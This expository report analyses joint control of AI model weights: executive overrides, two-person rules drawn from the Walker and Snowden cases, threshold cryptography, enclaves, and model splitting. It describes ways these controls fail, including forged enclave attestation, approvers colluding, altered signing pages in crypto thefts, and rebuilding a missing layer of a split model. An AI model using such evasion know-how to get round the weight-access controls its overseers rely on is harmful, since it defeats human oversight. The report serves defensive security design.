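Approval software can require a chief executive, like anyone else, to get a second person's agreement. But that person works for the chief executive, who may also be able to replace the head of security or order the administrators to grant an exception. At level 3, RAND makes a senior executive one of several people who must approve a new copy of the weights, so the executive can block a copy but can't make one alone. At level 4, the security team gets its own veto, "formally and in practice", over network, product and workplace decisions that could weaken security. Staff also receive instructions on whom to tell outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official seems to be seeking illegitimate access. These measures would make an override slow and visible. However, RAND wrote them for companies to adopt voluntarily, so the leaders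 who grant the security team a veto can usually withdraw it.

Anthropic recommends a stronger requirement for the whole industry. Once AI can dramatically accelerate research, it says, developers should restrict the ability of all staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around internal rules on using models. Anthropic also says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone. Its general argument is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That is a better reason for refusing to pause alone than for leaving a chief executive unchecked. Restricting staff access does slow research, but a check on Anthropic's chief executive would protect against abuse at Anthropic whatever its rivals did.

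The recommendation also applies only above a high threshold, which Anthropic provisionally sets at a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In February 2026 it considered Claude Opus 4.6 far from able to fully automate AI research. According to the blog post on the August edition, Anthropic still rated the risk low but was less confident, because its best task-based tests could no longer measure further improvement. Waiting for the threshold seems unwise, because by then a chief executive would already have the systems that the controls are supposed to restrict and would be better able to resist those controls.

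Anthropic's plan relies on logs of development work to detect concerning behaviour by insiders. The logs would record an override but not prevent it, and they would help only if someone the chief executive could not dismiss saw the warning. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects part of the board, to request external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. These reports appear every three to six months, so a reviewer would probably learn of an override long after it happened.

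RAND's fifth security level contains one rule that a leader could not reverse by giving orders to administrators. The keys to the weights have no recovery system, so nobody can give a person without a key another way in, whatever that person's rank. As a result, losing a key can make the data permanently unreadable. The rule also does not stop a chief executive from pressuring the employees who hold the keys.

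## How two-person rules have failed in military and intelligence work

AI companies have used two-person approval for model weights for only a few years and have published little about how often it fails. American military and intelligence agencies have tried to stop dishonest insiders for much longer, and official investigators examined what went wrong after two of their worst losses. In the first, a spy ring sold US Navy codes to the Soviet Union when one sailor could access them alone. In the second, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, promised a two-person rule after a huge leak but still had not properly implemented it more than eight years later.

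### The Walker spy ring

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the Navy sent all its operational orders to ships at sea through the Fleet Broadcasting System. Reading the encrypted messages required a code machine and secret code cards. The Navy relied on background checks, access limits and audits to protect this material, but a sailor with access could still handle it alone.

John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold code material to the Soviet Union from at least 1967 until he retired in 1976, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. His friend Jerry Whitworth, who did similar work, supplied more before and after Walker's retirement. Walker's brother and son joined the ring too. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *HPSCI Report* (1987) concluded that the Soviets had undoubtedly read many classified messages about submarine movements and tactics.

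The FBI arrested all four men in May 1985 after a long investigation. Heath (2005), in *An Analysis of the Systemic Security Weaknesses of the U.S. Navy Fleet Broadcasting System*, explains why the Navy's own checks were of little use. Background investigations were hasty, often late and based largely on hunches. Far too many people had access to the keys, and the audits could not have detected illicit copying even in theory. Many organisations shared responsibility for security, which left gaps between them. Unkenholz (1989), in *Command and Control Security*, points out that the code machines themselves worked as designed.

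A month after the arrests, the Secretary of Defense set up the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices. Its report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), found that people who handled codes did not have to meet any special standard of eligibility. It recommended that employees not work alone where Top Secret material was in use or stored, but let the heads of military departments and agencies grant waivers. In a comment on a blog post by Schneier (2005), someone who had served in the Navy at the time recalled that code material required two-person control after Walker's arrest. The Navy divided everyone into two groups, apparently by which lock combination they knew, and the rule became "a scheduling nightmare". This is one person's memory twenty years later, but it shows how hard such a rule can be to staff with a small crew.

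The new rule would have made Walker's work harder, because he would have needed a careless or corrupt partner. He did find three accomplices, though. Suppose that twenty people work in a radio room, two of them are spies, and a randomly chosen pair opens the safe each day. The two spies will be paired once in 190 days on average, so they have a 65% chance of opening the safe together at least once in 200 working days. Dividing the staff into two groups of ten and requiring one person from each to open the safe lowers the chance to about 46%, because two spies in the same group can never open it together. Both figures are high for a rule that sounds strict, and they assume that neither spy writes the duty roster.

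### The NSA after Snowden

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. After he leaked documents to the press, the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, introduced two-person access to data centres and rooms that held computing equipment, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). The rule was one of 40 measures, called Secure the Net, that the director wanted finished by June 2015. That month the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

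Congress asked for an independent check, which the Department of Defense Inspector General published as *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). Auditors chose seven measures they considered especially important and visited four sites, where they read logs, interviewed managers and tried to get into server racks. They concluded that the NSA had carried out two of the measures, partly carried out two more, including two-person access, and not effectively carried out the other three.

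Staff followed consistent procedures for letting people into the rooms, but the auditors found unlocked racks and other unsecured equipment inside at three of the four sites. The NSA had no guidance on managing keys and did not monitor people and equipment closely enough. Someone who entered with a colleague's approval to repair one machine might therefore have been able to reach others.

In July 2013 the NSA recorded that it had finished reducing the number of users with privileged access, meaning more access than ordinary work requires. It could not show the auditors how many there had been before or after, because it no longer had the spreadsheet that listed them. It had removed some users' privileges and made them reapply with a justification, but the number of privileged users rose steadily after a new enrolment process began.

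In early 2014 the NSA made all employees who were allowed to move data on removable media reapply for permission. It compared the number of requests with an earlier estimate that it could not support, and reported the difference as a reduction. The number of approved employees then grew for a year.

The Defense Department released a redacted version of the report in June 2017 in response to a freedom-of-information request (Government Executive, 2017). The NSA's technology director had asked the auditors to soften a sentence that described the agency as more concerned with taking action than with assessing risks and making a plan. He said that the NSA had needed to limit the danger quickly after the leak. The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted that the situation had been fluid and that the NSA had reduced some of the risk from insiders, but kept the sentence. Without a plan,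 the NSA could not tell whether a measure was finished, and it reported some as complete when they were only partly done.

The NSA agreed with all the auditors' recommendations in 2016, although the auditors thought several of its replies were incomplete. Two years later, the agency's inspector general listed two-person access to data centres and equipment rooms among the significant problems still outstanding. The same finding appeared in 2019 (Defense One, 2019). *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (Burgess, 2022) describes another report that repeated it. These later summaries use nearly the same words and don't give the number of rooms affected, so the remaining gap could have been large or small.

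### What the record cannot show

Neither case helps much in estimating how often a properly enforced two-person rule fails, because the Navy had no effective rule of this kind when Walker began and the NSA's was incomplete. When a rule works, the refused request or abandoned plan rarely leads to an inquiry, and undetected thefts are not investigated either. In 1980, a review of the Navy's known losses would have missed the Walker ring, which had been operating for at least thirteen years.

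Investigators knew their data were incomplete. The Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices complained that a lack of firm data had hampered its work. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence counted 27 Americans charged with espionage between 1984 and 1986. It asked whether there were others and how to detect them, but could not say how many there were. Secrecy further limits the known cases. The NSA audit became public only because somebody requested it, and many of its figures were removed.

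AI companies could collect better evidence than this by testing their own approvers. A security team could submit requests that should be refused, without warning the approvers, and record how many they accept. If approvers refuse all of 60 such requests, the company can be fairly confident that they would accept fewer than about 5% of similar ones, because approvers with a true acceptance rate of 5% would refuse all 60 less than 5% of the time. The test provides little evidence about approvers who collude with the person asking, but it does measure inattention, which the Navy and NSA cases do not.

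### Causes, and which of them apply to AI companies

The best-documented cause of these failures is that an organisation announces a rule and never finishes installing it. The same can happen at companies, which also have to install controls across many sites and systems, and where a manager who has promised a control by a certain date has a reason to call it finished. Most of what is publicly known about approval at AI companies comes from the companies themselves, much as Congress relied on the NSA's own count of 34 completed measures. The NSA's shortcomings came to light because outsiders visited and checked whether the racks were locked. An auditor who only reads a company's written procedures could easily miss a similar gap, such as an old server that still accepts a single password.

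The NSA hurried to install its controls and skipped the planning that would have shown whether they worked. An AI company that tightens security in the weeks after a theft could easily do the same. Urgency can also weaken controls in a more familiar way, by justifying exceptions. The NSA told its auditors that its mission requirements changed daily with world events, and a military unit may have to act before a second person can arrive. AI companies have a weaker case for exceptions. Copying weights to a new data centre can nearly always wait a few hours, even if a competitor is about to release a model. Shutting down a dangerous system may be too urgent to wait for a second person, but a company can let one person do that and still require two to restart it.

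People also skip checks because they assume that someone else has made them. Heath found security gaps between the many organisations responsible for the Navy's broadcasts. Unkenholz observed that people in the military often left security to a select few, and that specialists in codes, buildings, computers and personnel each looked after their own part. This evidence concerns whole organisations and does not show one member of a pair relying on the other, but AI development has the same weakness. A developer, a cloud company and a chip supplier may each protect part of a system and assume that another is checking who can copy the weights. Giving each of them a specific check to make would reduce the risk.

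Collusion is a risk wherever two people can come to trust each other. Walker's accomplices were two relatives and a friend, so he didn't need to approach strangers. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence found that most of the Americans caught between 1984 and 1986 had sold secrets for money, and that Walker and Whitworth had exemplary careers. Vetting would probably not have flagged either man. Code thieves also need access again whenever the codes change, whereas someone stealing model weights may need to copy them only once. That makes the 65% in the radio-room example more worrying for an AI company than for the Navy. Choosing approvers from other teams and changing them often would make it harder for a thief to recruit a partner in advance.

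Rank may produce the same result without any conspiracy. Walker left the Navy as a senior warrant officer, according to USNI News' *John Walker Spy Ring* (2014). Under a two-person rule, his partner might have been a much younger sailor reluctant to question him. Nothing in either case shows that this happened, but deference to rank remains a serious concern for AI companies, where a chief executive may ask a subordinate for an exception.

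The evidence that people approve requests out of habit is weaker. The number of privileged users at the NSA grew steadily, as it would if approvers rarely said no, and the auditors asked for procedures to make approvals more consistent. But the growth may simply reflect a larger workload, and the public version of the report leaves out the numbers that might settle the question. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence described a related attitude, in which intelligence staff treated colleagues who had passed a lie-detector test as an elite who needed less watching. Colleagues can also be an effective check. Jonathan Pollard, a naval intelligence analyst who gave thousands of secret reports to Israel, was arrested because his co-workers reported his suspicious behaviour, though he had been passing documents for two years by then. AI staff probably face more pressure to approve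 requests out of habit than NSA staff did, because they also review requests made by software.

Controls on codes are a better guide to protecting AI weights than controls on physical weapons. Guards can discover that a nuclear warhead is missing by counting, but counting does not reveal that someone has copied a code or a set of weights. AI companies can, however, log access to the weights, whereas Navy auditors in the 1970s had no comparable record of what a sailor did with a code card while he was alone with it.

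## Threshold keys on encrypted model weights

A two-person rule depends on locked racks, attentive colleagues and software that nobody can bypass. Encryption can replace some of these safeguards. If a company encrypts a model's weights and divides the decryption key among several keyholders, a stolen copy of the file is useless unless enough of them cooperate to decrypt it. The keyholders can belong to different organisations, so they need not all answer to one chief executive.

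### Dividing a secret

The standard way to divide a key is a form of secret sharing that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It uses the fact that determining a straight line takes two points.

Suppose that the secret is 11 and that any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 5, and uses the line f(x) = 11 + 5x, whose value at x = 0 is the secret. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Each keyholder receives one point on the line:

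- f(1) = 16
- f(2) = 21, which leaves 4
- f(3) = 26, which leaves 9

If the first two keyholders pool their shares, they see that the line goes from 16 to 4 in one step, so its slope is −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 16 − 5 = 11. The other two pairs of keyholders get the same answer.

The first keyholder knows only that the line has the value 16 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would fit with a slope of 16, a secret of 1 with a slope of 15, and so on through all 17 possible secrets. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, the share leaves every secret exactly as likely as before, and more computing power would not help. For a t-of-n threshold, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes t points to determine.

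Each share of a divided secret is as long as the secret, so dividing a model's weights directly would give each keyholder a file as big as the model. Encrypting the weights with a short key and dividing the key is much easier.

### Rebuilding a key, decrypting jointly and signing jointly

The simplest way to use the shares is to combine enough of them to rebuild the key. This works well for a backup. But after a single approval, whoever controls the machine that rebuilds the key can keep a copy and decrypt the weights alone from then on.

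Threshold decryption avoids rebuilding the key. Suppose an encrypted message comes with a number c, and dividing the message by c¹¹ decrypts it. The system uses numbers whose powers repeat every 17 steps, so c²⁸ equals c¹¹. The first keyholder sends c¹⁶ and the second sends c⁴, each using only their own share. The recipient computes (c¹⁶)² ÷ c⁴ = c²⁸ = c¹¹ and decrypts the message without learning the key, 11. Anyone could find shares this small by trial and error, but no practical way is known to find them with ordinary computers when the numbers are large. The next message comes with a different c, so it needs new approvals.

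Keyholders can also use their shares to sign a permission, such as "this program may load this model until Friday". A threshold signature doesn't decrypt anything, so it only restricts a machine that is set up to require it before acting. Its advantage is that it can specify which act the keyholders have approved, and for how long.

These methods are not yet routine. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers to submit threshold schemes for signing, decryption and other tasks. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes the aim as collecting reference material, which may lead to recommendations later. It seeks outputs that are interchangeable with those of ordinary cryptography, so a machine could check a joint signature as if one party had made it. According to NIST, teams submitted 60 preliminary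 write-ups over three rounds in 2026, including several designs meant to withstand quantum computers. *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (Brandao, 2026) originally announced an October deadline for full specifications and code, but NIST decided to confirm the deadlines only after the third round.

### Creating a key that nobody has seen

The dealer in the example knows the secret and could use it alone. Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each keyholder secretly picks a line and sends every other keyholder its value at that person's point. Suppose they pick these lines:

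- Keyholder 1: 3 + 2x
- Keyholder 2: 7 + 9x
- Keyholder 3: 1 + 11x

Keyholder 1 adds the three values at x = 1, which are 5, 16 and 12, and gets 33, or 16 modulo 17. The others get 4 and 9 in the same way. These are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to 11 + 5x modulo 17. But nobody has seen the 11, and no keyholder can work it out alone.

A dishonest keyholder could send inconsistent values so that the shares don't combine correctly. Practical schemes therefore include checks that detect cheating, and Brandão and Peralta require a proof that each scheme stays secure when some participants break its rules.

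Distributed key generation protects the key, but the developer may still have an unencrypted copy of the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, offers two remedies. The developer can train the model on well-secured machines, encrypt the weights, and destroy the unencrypted copy, or it can train the model inside protected hardware. The first is easier, but outside keyholders would have to take the developer's word that no copy or backup survived. A government that joined a scheme a year after training would have particular reason to doubt this.

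### From encrypted storage to a running model

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps code and data from the machine's owner. It can also produce a signed statement of which program it is running, a process known as remote attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how to load a model into an enclave with the help of one key server. With several keyholders in place of that server, the process could work like this:

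1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key so that only a threshold of keyholders can decrypt it. Both files can stay in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The host, which owns the machines, starts an enclave containing a small loading program. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a statement containing the temporary public key and a digital fingerprint of the program.
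3. Each keyholder checks the statement and decides whether to approve. Those who approve apply their shares to the encrypted data key, and encrypt the results so that only this enclave can read them.
4. The enclave combines the results, recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips.
5. The model runs until somebody shuts it down. The enclave then loses the data key, so the next start needs new approvals.

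Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a related arrangement the company was exploring, in which other parties would check the trusted code and run independent key servers. The company described the work as early and did not commit to a design. The stated purpose was to make data more confidential, but the same arrangement could let outsiders veto running a model. In 2023, Bluemke and colleagues had suggested requiring approval from several parties before outside researchers could access especially sensitive models.

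Dividing the key removes a serious weakness of a single key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the server's rules for releasing the key can, in effect, decrypt the weights. A company could require ten signatures for access and still let one administrator edit those rules. If each keyholder runs a separate server, an administrator can change the rules for only one share, as long as the keyholders do not all rent their servers from the same cloud company.

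Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key server offline for especially risky models, and connecting it only when someone needs to decrypt the weights. That would suit a model that a few researchers use once a month. A commercial service probably restarts some of its machines every day, and keyholders could not review each restart. They would have to let their servers approve any enclave running an accepted program, and personally review only new models and new versions of the program.

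Most of the keyholders' work would then be checking that program. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on chipmaker AMD's enclaves, explains that attestation proves what code a machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. A program with a hidden feature for copying the weights would pass attestation. Each keyholder therefore needs to read the source code, build the program from it independently, and compare the result with the program the host runs. If only the developer builds the program, the others cannot be sure that it matches the code they read. The keyholders also have to withdraw approval from old versions with known flaws, which an attacker could otherwise run.

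Anthropic's design keeps this work manageable by making the trusted program small. That program decrypts data, sends it to the AI chips and returns encrypted results. The rest of the software changes often but never handles unencrypted weights, so keyholders would not have to review it to protect the weights. They would still have to review it if they wanted a say in how people used the model.

### The moment when the weights are readable

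Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but chips need the decrypted weights to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted weights are still too slow for large models. While the model runs, its weights therefore exist in readable form on a machine that somebody owns.

An enclave reduces this exposure by encrypting the machine's memory, blocking the operating system from reading it and turning off debugging tools. The AI chip needs similar protection, which some NVIDIA chips provide. One NVIDIA design lets customers run a developer's model on their own premises while the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the design should stop people with administrative access to the machine, storage or network from seeing the weights. It does not protect against a dishonest person in charge of releasing keys, a flaw in the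 program that runs the model, or a physical attack.

Not all AI chips have these features. In 2025 Anthropic said that, until encrypted memory could be shared with AI chips, it would rely on its computing suppliers for physical security and for the software that separates one customer's work from another's. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's chips, describes their protection system as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect. A mathematical proof could in principle show which model produced an answer without relying on the chip maker, but MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* reports that this slows a model down by several orders of magnitude.

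The host can also block use of the model, whatever the threshold is. The AI company Cohere acknowledges in its *Security Model* that whoever operates the machines for its encrypted service can still stop or restart them. A consortium that wants to prevent any one member from blocking a model would need more than one member to host it, but each extra site is another place where someone might extract the weights.

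### Attacks on enclaves

Enclave makers ask customers to trust the host not to tamper with the hardware, and research in 2025 and 2026 showed how much depends on that trust. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. Some of these keys sign attestation statements, so an attacker could run AI work with no protection while appearing to use a protected NVIDIA chip. Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker needs both physical access and control of the machine's operating system. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no fix, because it does not claim to protect against physical attacks.

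*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a different attack, which forged attestation statements on Intel's enclaves. The attacker must already control the server's software and have brief physical access to the server. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the equipment costs under $200. The effect on AMD's enclaves was more limited. No simple software update can remove the weakness, and Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks fall outside what their enclaves are designed to stop.

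These results are less alarming for ordinary cloud customers than they sound. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that tightly guarded data centres resist such attacks better, because the attacker must install a device on the machine, which can't be done remotely.

Joint control is much harder, because the party that owns the data centre may be the one the other keyholders want to restrain. A company or government that hosts the model already has physical access and control of the software, and it can take as long as it likes. The cost of a $200 device would not deter an organisation that spends billions of dollars on chips, and the organisation needs to succeed on only one machine.

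Raising the threshold does not help against forged attestation, because all the keyholders would rely on the same false statement. They need evidence from a source other than the chip, such as inspectors from several parties at the data centre, or seals and cameras on the servers. The NSA struggled to finish installing these kinds of physical controls.

Some attacks do not need physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a malicious host could use software alone to read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation statements. AMD issued updates, so keyholders could refuse to approve machines that lack them. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a problem that may be harder to fix. Attestation checks which software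 is running but not where the machine is, and researchers found that an attacker could redirect a supposedly secure connection to a compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

### What cryptocurrency thefts show about approvals

Cryptocurrency owners have used joint keys for years, often through multi-signature accounts, which pay out only when a set number of keyholders sign. Large thefts from these accounts are useful evidence because the payments are public and the sums attract capable attackers. The FBI attributed the two thefts below to North Korean hackers. Both thefts are famous failures, so they cannot show how often such accounts work as intended.

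In March 2022 thieves took more than $600 million from Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine keys. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of them. Another organisation, the Axie DAO, held a fifth, but it had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf, and nobody revoked that permission when the arrangement ended. The thieves therefore obtained all five signatures by breaking into Sky Mavis, so in practice the threshold depended on one company's security. Nobody noticed the loss for six days, even though the payments were public.

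Thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The account needed three approvals, and the thieves got them from the real signers. They had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the account's software, and altered the page the signers used so that it showed a routine transfer. The signers were actually approving a change that gave the thieves control of the account. Requiring five or six signers would probably have made no difference if they had all used the same altered page.

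Keyholders of an AI model could easily make the same mistake as the signers at Bybit. They would be approving a digital fingerprint, a long string of characters that means nothing to a human reader. If they all use the developer's website to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the audited loading program, every approval depends on that website. Each keyholder should instead compute the fingerprint from its own build of the program, on its own machine, and have its signing device refuse anything that does not match. To avoid repeating Ronin's mistake, the keyholders should also check regularly who else can sign for them.

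## Splitting a model so that every run needs all parties

Encryption protects a model's weights until a machine decrypts them to run the model, and the machine's owner may then be able to copy them. Model splitting avoids this by never putting all the weights in one place. Each keyholder stores and runs a different part of the network, so the full model cannot run unless every keyholder cooperates. Martic and colleagues proposed the method because cryptographic alternatives were too slow for training large networks.

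### A training step with two parties

Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. In Martic and colleagues' example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds all the others. They train the model by repeating five steps:

1. Alice runs some training examples through her layer.
2. She sends the resulting activations to Bob.
3. Bob runs them through his layers, compares the results with the correct answers and works out how to adjust his weights.
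4. He sends Alice the gradients, which show how changes in her activations would have affected the error.
5. Alice uses the gradients to adjust her own weights.

After training, Alice sends Bob the activations for each new input, and Bob produces the answer. Either can stop the model by not replying. More parties can join if each takes a block of consecutive layers. Every run then needs all of them, which makes this an n-of-n threshold.

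### Retraining a missing part

Suppose that Bob wants to run the model without Alice. He has his own layers, and Martic and colleagues assume that he also has all the training data. He can put a new layer with random weights in place of Alice's and train the model until it works as well as before. This task is called model completion, and its difficulty is a fraction of the original training cost:

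MC-hardness(α) = inf E[C′(ℓ) / C(ℓ)], where ℓ = αℓ* + (1 − α)L₀

L₀ is the untrained model's loss, a measure of its error, and ℓ* is the lowest loss it reached in training. α is the share of the improvement from L₀ to ℓ* that Bob wants to recover, so α = 1 means full performance. C(ℓ) is the number of steps the original training took to reach loss ℓ, and C′(ℓ) is the number Bob needs. E is the average over repeated attempts, and inf means Bob uses the fastest retraining method available. If the original training took 60,000 steps to reach the target loss and Bob needs 21,000, the hardness is 0.35. Hardness is never negative, and it is at most 1 because Bob can always retrain the whole model from scratch.

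Martic and colleagues tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, on the ImageNet photograph collection. They also tested three agents that learn by trial and error, with A3C and Rainbow playing Atari games and IMPALA acting in the DeepMind Lab simulated environments. They reset one layer or block at a time, then retrained either the whole network or only the missing part. The table gives the range of the median amount of retraining needed across the reset parts, using whichever method needed less for each part.

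| Model | Cost of full recovery | Cost of recovering 80% of the improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 39–44% | 8–22% |
| ResNet50 | 34–36% | 1–8% |
| A3C | 11–66% | 5–57% |
| Rainbow, without the trained agent's experience | 70–71% | 59–66% |
| Rainbow, with that experience | 39–52% | 26–35% |
| IMPALA | 39–51% | 33–55% (for 90%) |

Partial recovery took little training for the image classifiers but often took a lot for the agents. An agent learns from its own play, and one with a missing layer plays too badly to gather useful experience. The Rainbow agent recovered much faster when it could learn from a stored record of the trained agent's play. Members of a consortium might well have similar records, because they would have run the model together many times.

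The number of missing weights made little difference. A3C's first layer contains less than 1% of its weights and a later layer contains 93%, yet the first layer took twice as much effort to replace (66% against 33%). Dividing a model into equal-sized parts would therefore not give keyholders equally strong vetoes.

All these figures are upper bounds on the true difficulty, because Bob might know a faster method than the few that Martic and colleagues tried. The AlexNet results suggest that faster methods exist. Recovering 90% of the improvement took exactly 50% as much training as it had originally, for every layer and in every attempt. The researchers scheduled the first cut in the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, after 60,000 batches of images in the original training and 30,000 in retraining. Loss often falls sharply after such a cut, so the 50% probably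 reflects this schedule more than the difficulty of replacing the missing layer.

The networks were also tiny by current standards. AlexNet had about 26 million weights, while leading models now have hundreds of billions or more. Because the experiments removed only one layer or block at a time, they are closer to a case in which four of five keyholders want to exclude the fifth. They don't show what would happen if Alice and Bob each held half the model. If a model cost $500 million to train and the 40% figure held, the four keyholders would need $200 million, which would stop most thieves but probably not four governments.

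Bob may be able to do better still, because he sees Alice's activations whenever they run the model. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) showed that a party in Bob's position could use activations to build a working substitute for the hidden part, knowing only that part's design. The attacker followed the protocol throughout, so the other party could not detect the attack. On images of handwritten digits, the model with a substitute for one hidden layer was 97% accurate, against 98% for the original. With substitutes for six hidden layers, accuracy fell to 63%. These were small image networks, and the attack ran on a personal computer. Alice's single layer would probably give her a weak veto, so each keyholder should hold many layers.

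That becomes harder if the consortium wants a threshold below unanimity. For a two-of-three threshold, it could divide the model into three parts and give each keyholder a different pair of parts, so that any two keyholders together have the whole model. Each keyholder then lacks only a third of it. A three-of-five threshold requires ten parts, with six for each keyholder, and any two keyholders together lack only one of the ten. Secret sharing does not have this problem, because a group below the threshold learns nothing about the secret.

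### Parts that stop fitting together

A patient thief could steal the parts of a split model one at a time. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose that neighbouring keyholders regularly change their parts in ways that cancel out. In a simplified example, one part multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, for a total of 30. The two holders pick a random number, say 2, and one doubles the 6 to 12 while the other halves the 5 to 2.5. The parts together still multiply by 30, but a thief who stole the 6 last week and the 2.5 today would have parts that multiply by 15. In a real network, the holders use large random matrices instead of a single random number, and discard the matrices after each change.

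This has little effect on a model's behavior or speed. Two small language models behaved almost exactly as before after 10,000 changes. A change every 30 seconds slowed a Llama model with 1 billion weights by about 3%, although Long and colleagues simulated all the participants on one machine and did not test real network delays.

Changing the parts regularly could make theft much less likely. Suppose that each month a thief has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each of five keyholders. If the parts stay the same, he has a 19% chance of robbing all five within a year. If the parts change every month, he has to rob all five in the same month, and his chance over the year falls to about 0.01%. Changing the parts is less useful against a spy who stays inside a keyholder's systems, because the spy can record each change and update the stolen part.

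Long and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could repair mismatched parts of a Llama model, which is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The attacker had every layer, but none of the layers fitted together, and at first the model predicted text about as badly as an untrained one. Retraining it to a set level of accuracy, rather than to the original model's full performance, took about 60% of the computing needed to reach that level from scratch. This figure is an upper bound, and it is not directly comparable with the 40% in many of the 2018 tests, because here the attacker had all the parts in mismatched form.

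The method assumes that most participants are honest and that no attacker controls enough computers to hold every part at once. These assumptions suit a project with thousands of volunteers better than a consortium of five, whose members could agree to pool their parts at any time. Long and colleagues also warn that nobody can inspect the weights for safety problems. A consortium could combine the parts to inspect them, but that would create the complete copy it was trying to avoid.

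Some designs give one participant such a copy from the start. In Deng, Jiang and colleagues' *Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (2026), each company or person that trains part of a model hides that part from the other trainers, but a fully trusted verifier, which can be one of the trainers, sees every part. That may be acceptable when the aim is to divide payments fairly, but in a consortium that wants joint control, the verifier could run the model alone.

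### Computing on weights that nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation divides every weight among the keyholders instead of giving each of them whole layers. Suppose a weight is 7 and two keyholders hold shares of 4 and 3. To multiply the weight by an input of 5, each keyholder multiplies their own share by 5, and the results, 20 and 15, add up to 35 without either keyholder seeing the 7. Real systems choose the shares at random from a very large range, so that one share reveals nothing about the weight.

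Other steps in a network are harder to divide. Many depend on whether a number is above zero, which neither keyholder can tell from its share alone. The keyholders have to exchange many messages to find out, and these steps account for most of the overhead.

Homomorphic encryption avoids these messages because one machine does the whole computation on encrypted weights. The keyholders can divide the key that decrypts the answer. Both methods give a stronger guarantee than splitting by layers, because a party without enough shares has no partial model to retrain.

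In 2018, Martic and colleagues estimated that each multiplication takes more than 24 times the normal amount of computation with multi-party computation, and more than 1,000 times with homomorphic encryption. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems and is the best recent overview for language models. The largest conventional model that any of these systems had run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights and was run in 2024. The table shows the time needed to generate one token (a word or part of a word).

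| Method | 7–13 billion weights (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-party computation with keys prepared in advance (SIGMA) | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Three-party computation (PUMA) | 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Both techniques combined, two parties (BumbleBee) | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption, one request at a time (NEXUS) | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

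Without protection, a 70-billion-weight model takes tens of milliseconds per token. Das and colleagues put the slowdown from protection at 1,000 to 100,000 times. The table's figure for the fastest system excludes preparation, which for a 70-billion-weight model would require about 1.4 terabytes of new keys for each run. The systems rest on different assumptions, so the table is a guide to the range of overheads, not a ranking.

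Progress has been gradual. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran models 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as SIGMA. Closing a thousandfold gap would take seventeen successive speedups of 1.5 times. *ENSI* (2025) handled fairly long inputs of 2,048 tokens, but with a model of only 700 million weights.

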